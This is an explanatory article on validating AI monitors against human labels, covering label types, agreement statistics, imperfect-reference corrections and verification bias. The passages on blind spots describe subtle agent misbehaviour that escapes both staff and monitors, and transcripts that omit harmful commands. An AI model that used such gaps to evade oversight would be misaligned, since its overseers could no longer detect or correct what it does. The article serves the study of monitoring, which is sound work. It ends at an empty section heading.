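# When human judgment is a valid gold standard for evaluating AI monitors

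## What human labels stand for in a monitor test

An AI monitor is an automated system that reads inputs, outputs or actions and flags the ones that are harmful, forbidden or suspicious. Many monitors are safety classifiers, models that only sort texts or images into safe and unsafe. Others are general language models instructed to read a transcript, the record of what another model saw and did, and report anything worrying. Social media platforms run monitors on posts, chatbot developers run them on conversations, and AI companies now run them on the AI agents that write the companies' research code.

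People see very little of what passes through AI monitoring systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of internal monitoring, from probes on a model's internal activity up to an automated investigation, before any human response. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Developers therefore rely heavily on the monitor being accurate. They usually check this by collecting human verdicts on a sample of items and counting how often the monitor's verdicts match. Whether that count measures accuracy depends on what the human verdicts are about.

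### An ordinary validation

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe output from image generators, contains a typical example. To choose a classifier for their generated images, the researchers drew a random sample of 400, and two people independently labelled each one safe or unsafe. When the two disagreed, they discussed the image until they agreed on a label. Three existing classifiers then classified the same images. The SD Safety Checker matched the human labels on 59.0%, Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5% and the Moderation API on 89.2%, and the researchers adopted the Moderation API.

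A reference label is the verdict against which testers score a monitor, and it is a gold label if they treat it as correct. Teams combine individual answers into a gold label in different ways. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators labelled 1,440 responses and a third person resolved their disagreements. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) used the majority answer of five annotators and dropped every item whose majority was "uncertain" or that had no single leading answer. Dropping such items probably makes the test easier, because people found the remaining items clear.

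Testers also report how far the annotators agreed with each other, often as kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often they use each label. The *SalamahBench* annotators agreed on 85.83% of responses with a kappa of 0.714, which implies that p_e is about one half. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a tweet was a scam, but their average kappa was 0.25. Scams were rare, and three people who always answered "no" would have agreed on every tweet without identifying any scams.

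A monitor that never flags anything can collect a high agreement score in just this way, which is why testers split the score up. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of truly harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all items that are truly harmful:

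precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On 1,000 test items, half of them harmful, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 450 harmful items and 5 harmless ones, so its precision is about 99%. On 100,000 items of which 100 are harmful, the same monitor flags 90 harmful items and 999 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%. Harmful items tend to be rare in real traffic, as in the second example. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of its agents' coding work over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, set off moderate-severity alerts.

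The way a tester draws the sample can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) checked an automated judge on 152 responses, half of which the judge had called safe and half unsafe. Three annotators gave 228 verdicts on each half. They disagreed with the judge in 27 verdicts on the "unsafe" half and 4 on the "safe" half. If the annotators were right, and each verdict counts as a case, the judge caught 201 of 205 harmful cases, a sensitivity of 98%. If the same judge flagged 2% of 10,000 responses, with the same error rate for each label, about 176 of the 200 it flagged would be harmful, as would about 172 of the 9,800 it passed. Its sensitivity would then be about 51%.

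Four overturned verdicts are weak evidence for that figure. The error rates would probably change too, because ordinary traffic would contain many more plainly harmless responses than a safety test does. This is distribution shift, a difference between the items on which testers validated a monitor and the items on which someone uses it.

### Reaction, policy and fact

All of these definitions use the word "truly", and what makes an item truly harmful depends on the question being asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes labels that record annotators' own beliefs from labels that apply one belief set out in guidelines. In its experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed on average 73.9% of the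 time, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group got the question about criteria with only a short definition, and agreed no more than the first group (72.5%, kappa 0.15). Without detailed guidelines, people seem to have relied on their own views.

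A reaction label records a person's own response. Human judgment partly determines the truth here, because a post is offensive to a group of people if they take offence at it. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, is based on this view. Its developers treat safety as "a matter of social consensus rather than objective truth" and put a text in a category such as hate when at least 60% of annotators did so. They don't report agreement between annotators because, they argue, such figures assume a single correct label.

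Suppose a rater finds a joke about immigrants harmless but clicks "offensive" by accident. Her label is wrong because it misreports her reaction. If she had really taken offence, no expert could correct her. But a pool of raters who report their own reactions accurately can still misrepresent how other people would react. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and they think it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators to get a representative picture of opinion on a single item.

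A policy label records whether an item breaks a written rule. For example, if a rule bans pictures of weapons except in museum displays, a rater who marks a photograph of a sword in a museum case as a violation has made a mistake, whatever her own opinion of the picture, and anyone can show her the clause she missed. Such mistakes are fairly common. The annotators for *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image classifiers that must follow changing policies, had instructions to judge by the policy text and not by personal preference, but they still made mistakes where a small clause changed the correct answer. Large platforms try to limit such mistakes. According to *CoPE* (2025), they write their policies as black-and-white codes and largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion.

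Where rules leave gaps, two opposite labels can both be correct. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, studied this at Reddit, where volunteer and company rules overlap. They compared a moderation model's decisions with those of human moderators, then used another language model to check whether each decision followed from the written rules. On a representative sample of 26,902 decisions, the moderation model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 45.7% when measured against the moderators' decisions. The auditing model classified 92.3% of the moderation model's decisions as defensible. Among 6,760 disagreements in a sample weighted towards contested cases, it attributed only 19.4% to error by the moderation model.

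The contrast is less stark than it looks. F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderator left up, while the defensible share counts every decision, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. A decision also counted as defensible when the rules supported the opposite decision equally well, and the auditor was a language model whose judgments in these figures had no human check. In about 6% of decisions, the model and the moderator agreed on something that the auditor could not derive from the rules at all, which may be the more informative result. Such cases are hard to sort out afterwards because annotators seldom note which guideline they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out.

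A fact label estimates something that is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. For example, if a login routine accepts a secret password known only to its author, a reviewer who reads the code and approves it is wrong, even if twenty colleagues agree with her. Whether an agent deceived its user is also a question of fact, though it is harder to settle.

Human raters can be less accurate than an AI rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online participants checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6%, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. A separate group of high-quality human raters supplied the correct answers used to score them all. The result therefore shows that an ordinary pool of people, recruited for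 general competence, judged factual accuracy less well than an AI they might be asked to grade, not that people cannot judge it.

Some scholars would reject the category of fact labels altogether. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a social history of data annotation, calls ground truth "essentially a construct of human consensus". This fairly describes reaction labels and much in policy labels, since somebody chose the categories and wrote the rules. It is less convincing about the login routine. People decided that hidden passwords matter and what to call them, but the password is in the code whether or not they agree that it is.

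In tests of agent monitors, a single label often mixes fact with policy. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, assembled 2,293 records of AI agents at work, each with a safe or unsafe label and a flag for borderline cases. For the 1,476 records that concern safety, they supply both strict and lenient labels. An annotator can check the record to see whether an agent deleted a file, but whether the deletion was unsafe depends on which standard applies.

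### Reading one score in different ways

The Moderation API agreed with the two annotators on 89.2% of 400 images and disagreed on 43. If the annotators were reporting their own reactions, the classifier predicted what they settled on about nine times in ten, and the 43 disagreements are its errors, apart from a few misclicks by the annotators. It would still be unclear whether two people can represent the public that will see the images.

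If the annotators had been applying a written policy, the 43 images would need rechecking, because the classifier, the annotators or the rule could be at fault. The other 357 could also contain errors, given what O'Herlihy and Català found among cases of agreement.

When the label is a matter of fact, such as whether a picture shows a real, identifiable person, we can infer little about accuracy from the 89.2% until we know how often the annotators were right. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a checker that never made a mistake would have scored only 80.6% against the majority vote, and a worse checker that repeated the raters' mistakes would have scored higher.

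The meaning of disagreement between annotators also depends on the kind of question. On a question about feelings, a kappa of 0.20 mostly reflects differences in how people feel. On a policy question, Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement as a problem to fix, since either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. On a yes-or-no question of fact, disagreement means that at least one annotator is wrong, though annotators can also all agree on a wrong answer.

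### What a usable reference requires

Human labels can serve as the reference if people can perceive the relevant evidence, if they answer the question the monitor has to answer, and if their errors are small and not shared with the monitor.

The condition testers most easily take for granted is that human labelers can perceive the failures in question. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog described AI judges that reviewed conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. The judges reported some failures that users had complained about, some that showed only in a shift of tone, and some that users seemed unable to perceive. Those users' ratings could not confirm or refute the last kind of report. An expert with the full record and a few hours to study it might do better, so whether the condition holds depends on who the labelers are and what information and time they have.

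Annotators have to answer the same question as the monitor, because a monitor that applies a policy perfectly will still look inaccurate against labels that record feelings. Matching the question removes only one of many sources of disagreement. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test with labels from a language model, ten annotators per item saw the item, its risk category and the relevant rule, and said whether the item broke that rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time on chatbot responses.

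The labels that annotators can choose from also matter. An agent that avoids harm only because it taps the wrong button is not safe in the sense a tester cares about. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts could therefore choose a separate label for incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions.

How many label errors a test can tolerate depends on how far apart the scores are. A handful of wrong labels among 400 images could not have reversed a ranking of 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2%, but it could easily reverse the order of two monitors one point apart. Keeping human errors independent of machine errors takes more design. The phone-agent study hid the automated scores, the reference labels and the other expert's verdicts from each annotator, which removes the most direct way for a machine's mistake to influence a human label.

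Hiding scores does not help when the same cases are hard for both people and monitors. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and the company treated this as evidence in the monitor's favour. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that the match means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Misbehaviour subtle enough to escape both the employees and the monitor would never enter the comparison.

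OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. The reference label is correct because the experimenters put the harm there themselves, so no rater has to notice it. GovAI adds that the detection rates are informative only if the constructed attacks resemble real ones.

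## How label errors distort a monitor's measured accuracy

Human labels contain mistakes, and a tester who treats every label as correct blames some of those mistakes on the monitor. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because they evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with the best existing one, which is seldom perfect. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) distinguishes a test's true sensitivity from its "apparent" sensitivity, the share of the reference test's positives that the new test also detects. For a monitor, apparent sensitivity is the share of items people labelled harmful that the monitor flags, and apparent specificity is the share of items people labelled harmless that it leaves unflagged. Comparing a monitor with human labels measures these apparent figures, not its true sensitivity and specificity.

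The calculations below apply mainly to policy and fact labels, where each item has a true answer that people can get wrong.

### When people and the monitor err independently

In this example, 200 of 10,000 items are harmful. The human labellers have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, while the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. We assume for now that, given whether an item is harmful, the monitor's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. The monitor is then just as likely to flag a harmful item that the labellers missed as one they caught. Its chance of flagging a harmless item is also the same whether or not they labelled that item correctly.

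People correctly label 180 of the 200 harmful items. They also label 2% of the 9,800 harmless items, or 196, as harmful, so they label 376 items harmful in total. The monitor flags 95% of the 180 that are harmful, or 171, and 1% of the 196 that are harmless, or about 2. It therefore flags about 173 of the 376, an apparent sensitivity of 46%.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
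| People label harmful | 173 | 203 | 376 |
| People label harmless | 115 | 9,509 | 9,624 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The apparent specificity is 9,509 out of 9,624, or 98.8%, which is close to the true 99%. The monitor and the labellers agree on 96.8% of items, barely more than the 96.2% a monitor would reach by never flagging anything.

To write this in general, let π be prevalence, Se sensitivity and Sp specificity, with H for the human labellers and M for the monitor. An item that people label harmful is either a harmful item they caught or a harmless item they got wrong, and the monitor flags those two kinds at different rates:

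apparent sensitivity = [π·Se_H·Se_M + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_H)(1 − Sp_M)] / [π·Se_H + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_H)]

The items that people label harmless also come in two kinds, so the specificity formula has the same shape:

apparent specificity = [(1 − π)·Sp_H·Sp_M + π(1 − Se_H)(1 − Se_M)] / [(1 − π)·Sp_H + π(1 − Se_H)]

Nearly all of the fall from 95% to 46% comes from human false alarms. If people still missed 20 harmful items but raised no false alarms, they would label 180 items harmful. The monitor would flag 171 of these, so its apparent sensitivity would still be 95%. If people instead caught all 200 harmful items but still raised 196 false alarms, the monitor would flag 192 of the 396 items they labelled harmful, or 48%. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so in the original example, where people make both kinds of error, a false alarm rate of only 2% means that more than half of the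 items they labelled harmful are harmless. Even a monitor that made no mistakes would have an apparent sensitivity of only 48% against those labels.

The monitor's apparent sensitivity therefore depends heavily on small differences in the labellers' specificity. It would be 62% if their specificity were 99%, and 90% if it were 99.9%. Few teams know their labellers' specificity to a tenth of a percentage point.

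A false alarm rate around 2% is plausible. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures rule-breaking content. They compared single professional reviewers with a majority vote of three, scoring both against labels decided by policy experts. The majority vote's false alarm rate was 1.9 percentage points lower in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, so the single reviewers must have wrongly flagged at least that share of acceptable items. Expert-labelled test sets probably contain more borderline content than ordinary traffic, so the rate in ordinary traffic may be lower.

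*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulations of a perfectly accurate radiology AI, with 10,000 cases and a simulated language model as the imperfect labeller. When 10% of cases had the disease and the labeller's specificity was 90%, the radiology AI's measured sensitivity fell to about 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but the formula above then yields 69%.) When 90% of cases had the disease, lowering the labeller's sensitivity from 100% to 90% cut the AI's measured specificity to about 53%, because nearly half of the cases labelled healthy actually had the disease.

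A balanced test set, half harmful and half harmless, avoids the worst of this distortion. With 5,000 harmful items among the 10,000, the monitor's apparent sensitivity would be 93% and its apparent specificity 90%. The error in specificity is larger because the 500 harmful items that people missed are labelled harmless, so the monitor's correct flags on them count as false alarms. A team that tests on a balanced set and then spot-checks real traffic could see apparent sensitivity halve even if the monitor and the labellers haven't changed.

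If a tester knows the human error rates, some algebra recovers the monitor's true ones. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared several such corrections. The one that worked best under independence, which Staquet and colleagues developed for medical tests, amounts to this for sensitivity:

corrected sensitivity = (Sp_H × all monitor flags − flags that people labelled harmless) / (items people labelled harmful − (1 − Sp_H) × all items)

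In the example, that is (0.98 × 288 − 115) / (376 − 200), or 167/176, which gives back the true 95%. Such corrections can be large. In one clinical dataset that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, a cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV was judged against biopsies, which were assumed to have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

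For rare harms, the correction is unstable because it divides by a small difference between two larger numbers. If the tester in the example assumed a human specificity of 98.5% instead of 98%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%. Assuming 97% would give a sensitivity of 216%, which is impossible. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the average corrected sensitivity at a prevalence of 1% was over five trillion.

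### When they make the same mistakes

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* says it is reasonable to assume that two tests' errors are independent if the tests work by different mechanisms. That is hard to claim for people and monitors. They often read the same text, many monitors learned from human labels, and a post that looks like a threat out of context can mislead both. How much their errors overlap is an empirical question that later sections take up, but even a modest overlap changes the calculation.

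In the extreme case, a monitor copies the human labels exactly. It flags the same 376 items, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 98%, the same as the labellers'. This monitor is worse than the one in the example on both measures, yet its apparent sensitivity is more than twice as high.

Statisticians describe the cases in between with two covariance terms, one for harmful items and one for harmless items:

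cov₁ = P(both flag | harmful) − Se_H·Se_M

cov₀ = P(both flag | harmless) − (1 − Sp_H)(1 − Sp_M)

Each term is the rate at which people and the monitor both call an item harmful, minus the rate that independence would produce. Both terms are zero under independence. When they are positive, people and the monitor tend to miss the same harmful items and to raise the same false alarms. The numerator of apparent sensitivity then becomes

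π(Se_H·Se_M + cov₁) + (1 − π)[(1 − Sp_H)(1 − Sp_M) + cov₀]

while the denominator stays the same, because it depends only on the human labels.

The monitor's apparent sensitivity can vary widely even if its accuracy and the labellers' accuracy stay fixed. In the example, people catch 180 of the 200 harmful items and the monitor catches 190, so they catch between 170 and 180 of the same ones. Among the harmless items, people raise 196 false alarms and the monitor raises 98, and anywhere from none to all of the monitor's could be on items that people also flagged. Of the 376 items people flagged in total, the monitor could therefore flag anywhere from 170 to 278, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 45% to 74%, although its true sensitivity is 95%. Most of that range comes from shared false alarms, which can raise the monitor's score by more than 25 points.

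A monitor's measured sensitivity can exceed its true sensitivity when the monitor and the human labelers miss the same cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test never raises a false alarm but detects only half of the sick patients. If the two tests' errors are independent, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has an apparent sensitivity of 80%. If the tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among sick patients, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, because more of the patients it misses are also missed by the reference test and so are left out of the calculation.

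A tester cannot measure the two covariances without the true answers, and assuming that they are zero is risky. In the example, if people and the monitor shared ten false alarms instead of two, the correction for independent errors would put the monitor's sensitivity at 99.6% instead of 95%. For the monitor that copies the labels, the same correction would give a sensitivity of 209%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that all the corrections they tested performed poorly when the two tests' errors were clearly correlated.

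Sometimes a tester can at least tell the direction of the dependence. Obradović says that two tests have a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the reference test is wrong about a case, the new test is more likely than not to be wrong about it too. This can hold for sick patients, for healthy ones or for both. His main application is a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers evaluated against laboratory PCR tests. Both tests use a swab, and if the swab picked up no virus, both will probably miss the infection. In the manufacturer's final results, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and never raises a false alarm, and estimated that the rapid test really missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections. A transcript that leaves out the command an agent used to delete a file is like a swab without virus, because neither a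 human reviewer nor a monitor can find the harm in it.

Obradović also worked out what a tester can conclude from the human error rates and the four counts in the table above without assuming anything about dependence. In the example, the human error rates imply that 180 of the 376 items people labelled harmful really are harmful, as are 20 of the other 9,624. The monitor flagged 173 of the 376, and those could all be truly harmful or all be among the 196 human false alarms. It also flagged 115 items that people labelled harmless, which could include all 20 of the missed harmful ones or none of them. So the monitor caught between 0 and 193 of the 200 harmful items, which puts its true sensitivity between 0% and 96.5%. Its true specificity is between 97.1% and 99.0%. No analysis of the same data could narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

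The bounds are this wide because harm is rare here. In one of Obradović's examples, half the patients are sick, the reference test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and the two tests agree on 90% of patients. The new test's sensitivity then lies between 80% and 100%. If the new test tends to repeat the reference test's errors in both groups, the upper limit falls to 90%.

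Extra assumptions help only if they are true. If the tester in the 10,000-item example assumed that the monitor and the labellers tend to err on the same items, both harmful and harmless, they would calculate an upper limit of 42.5% for the monitor's sensitivity. The real sensitivity is 95%, which the assumption wrongly rules out because this monitor's errors are independent of the labellers'.

#### How a better monitor ends up with a lower score

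Testers often use human labels to choose between monitors. Label errors affect the candidates unequally if some share more errors with the labellers than others do. For example, a monitor might catch 170 of the 200 harmful items, including 168 that the labellers also caught. It might also raise 147 false alarms, including 120 on items that the labellers also wrongly flagged. The table below compares this monitor with the others on the same 10,000 items and human labels.

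| Monitor | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 100% | 47.9% | 99.8% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 99% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| Partly shared errors | 85% | 98.5% | 76.6% | 99.7% |
| Copies the human labels | 90% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who ranked the monitors by apparent sensitivity would put the copy first, the monitor with partly shared errors second, and the monitor that is never wrong third. Collecting more labels of the same quality would make the tester more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

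Something similar seems to happen in tests of automated fact-checkers. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied datasets in which people had marked machine-written summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence, then combined the verdicts either strictly, failing a summary if any sentence failed, or leniently, by taking the average. On two of the four datasets, the lenient scores correlated better with the human labels for all five models. On HaluEval, for instance, Qwen3-8B reached a correlation of 0.40 with averaging and 0.31 with the strict rule. On the other two datasets, averaging correlated better for three of the five models.

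The models may have wrongly failed some sentences, since one such error ruins a strict score but barely changes an average. The researchers checked the models against manual labels on 492 sentences and found error rates low enough to rule this out. An annotator also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had failed in summaries people had called faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. People had apparently passed summaries that were mostly right, so a checker that does the same scores higher than one that follows the definition. People might make the same mistake when reading a long transcript with one harmful step.

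Human labels also limit the measured accuracy of a monitor that applies different standards. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained corrections for safety classifiers on a reference verdict that sometimes differed from the human labels in two public datasets. A correction that reproduced this verdict perfectly would have matched the human labels on only 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which tested hate speech classifiers on German TikTok comments, acknowledges that scoring by majority human label "structurally disadvantages classifiers whose decision boundary diverges from the human one". This disadvantage is unfair only if the labels are meant to record something other than people's reactions.

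On questions of policy and fact, the ceiling means that an ordinary validation can never show a monitor to be better than its labellers, because every item on which the monitor is right and they are wrong counts against it. Obradović notes that US Food and Drug Administration guidance on diagnostic tests includes the same point about any reference test. His bounds help somewhat, because they can include values above the reference test's own accuracy, but they show only that the new test could be better.

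### Estimating how common harm is

Platforms and AI developers also use labels to estimate prevalence, for example the share of posts that break a rule. Here, too, simply counting labels gives the wrong answer:

measured rate = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

In the example, people label 3.76% of the items harmful, nearly twice the true 2%. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen turned this equation around in 1978 to correct the results of medical screening:

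corrected rate = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the human error rates, the formula gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88, or exactly 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to human graders.

Labels overstate a harm's prevalence when its true prevalence is below (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)], and understate it when true prevalence is above that threshold. For the labellers in the example, the threshold is 16.7%, so they will overcount nearly any rare harm.

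Dobi and colleagues show that when violations are rare, false positives distort the measured rate far more than missed violations do. At Pinterest, a language model labels a daily sample of content and people check part of its work. Suppose 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a given rule, and the labeller detects 90% of it. A false positive rate of just 0.1% would make the measured rate about 90% too high, and roughly half of the apparent violations would be false. Missing 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by at most 10%, however rare they are, but the proportional error from false positives grows without limit as violations become rarer. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until the language model has relabelled the same items and human experts have reviewed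 the apparent violations that contributed most.

The team doesn't use the Rogan–Gladen correction by default. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The 10,000-item example is well above that threshold, since the labellers' false positive rate is 2% and the measured rate is 3.76%. One reason not to apply the correction by default is that it adds uncertainty. For rare violations, most of this uncertainty comes from the estimated false positive rate, and estimating that rate precisely requires checking many harmless items. If the tester in the example estimated it from 1,000 items known to be harmless, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.9 percentage points, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%.

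With fewer checks, the correction can become useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often language models recommend titles that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, set negative rates to zero. With an estimated specificity of 91 out of 94, this affects every measured rate below 3.2%. A team monitoring for a harm with a prevalence of 0.1% could therefore easily report zero.

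The correction also fails when the labeller's verdicts carry almost no information, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case, involving an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Its sensitivity was zero and, with no false alarms, its specificity was one, so the formula divides zero by zero. The language model that graded the conversations had often recorded such defects, but the check didn't use its grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a hard-coded rule.

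More often, the error rates exist but don't carry over to the new setting. The correction still works when prevalence changes, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over rival methods, but it requires the labeller's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with language models that graded two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's value of Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared conclusive. A developer who measures a monitor's error rates on one agent's transcripts and reuses them for the next agent takes the same risk.

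Error rates can also vary within one dataset. Pinterest measures the share of views, not of posts, so a mistake on a popular image counts for more than a mistake on an image few people saw. If popular content is also harder to judge, error rates from a convenient test set will be wrong for this purpose. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample.

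Measuring the error rates requires reference answers, which usually come from a group of people. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the truth. In the 10,000-item example, the monitor flags 2.88% of items. A tester who took the human labels as correct would put its sensitivity at 46% and its specificity at 98.8%. The correction would then change 2.88% to 3.76%, which is the rate at which people label items harmful and is further from the true rate of 2%.

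To correct for label errors, a tester needs separate knowledge of the human error rates, for instance from items built so that the correct label is known, or from a slower and more careful review. A tester can also use a latent-class model, which infers all the raters' error rates from the pattern of their agreement. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that three classifiers with independent errors are enough for this, and that the results usually reveal when the errors are not independent. The paper gives no solution for correlated errors.

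### When people check only what the monitor flagged

The example so far assumes that people label all 10,000 items. Few organisations can afford that, and the obvious way to save money is to have people review only the items the monitor flagged. Suppose these reviewers make no mistakes. They examine the 288 flagged items in the example and find 190 harmful and 98 harmless, so the monitor's precision is 66%. They learn nothing about the 10 harmful items among the 9,712 that the monitor passed. If the monitor had missed 1,000 harmful items instead of 10, its sensitivity would be 16% instead of 95%, but the reviewers would have seen the same 288 items. The Anthropic staff who review about 50 flagged transcripts a week have the same limitation. If they choose the transcripts at random, they can estimate precision, but not how much the monitors miss.

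Sensitivity calculated from the reviewed items alone would be 100%, because the monitor flagged every harmful item among them. Specificity would be 0%, because every harmless item among them is a false alarm. This distortion is called verification bias, and it has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

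Checking some of the unflagged items reduces the problem if the tester weights the results properly. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, compared with three-quarters of those with abnormal scans, so the 5 cancers represent about 50 and the 50 represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

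This correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy on the basis of the scan alone. It also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if they had found two, it would have been 77%. Cronin and Vickers also cite a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

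This problem is worse for good monitors because they leave so few harmful items unflagged. Suppose the tester in the 10,000-item example labels a random 500 of the 9,712 unflagged items. There is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of the 10 missed items, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. If it contains one, that item represents about 19 missed items, and the estimate drops to 91%. Finding none is also compatible with a much worse monitor. At 95% confidence, it only rules out that more than about 0.6% of unflagged items are harmful, and a rate of 0.6% would mean 58 missed items and a sensitivity of 77%.

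Organisations often rely on other signals for the unflagged items, such as complaints from users or reports from staff, so harm that nobody reports is counted as no harm. In medicine, using different reference tests for the two groups is called differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray examination, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether a blood clot showed up later. According to the article, using a better reference test for the positives than for the negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

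Reviewers' mistakes make it even harder to check the unflagged items. If the reviewers have the error rates from the start of the example, they will call about 10 of the 500 unflagged items harmful, and on average fewer than one of those will be a real miss. Across all 9,712 unflagged items, that is about 203 apparent misses. The reviewers will also confirm only 173 of the monitor's 288 flags. A tester who corrects for verification bias but trusts these labels will calculate the monitor's sensitivity as 173 / (173 + 203), or 46%.

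## Distorted images: whether people and machines make the same mistakes

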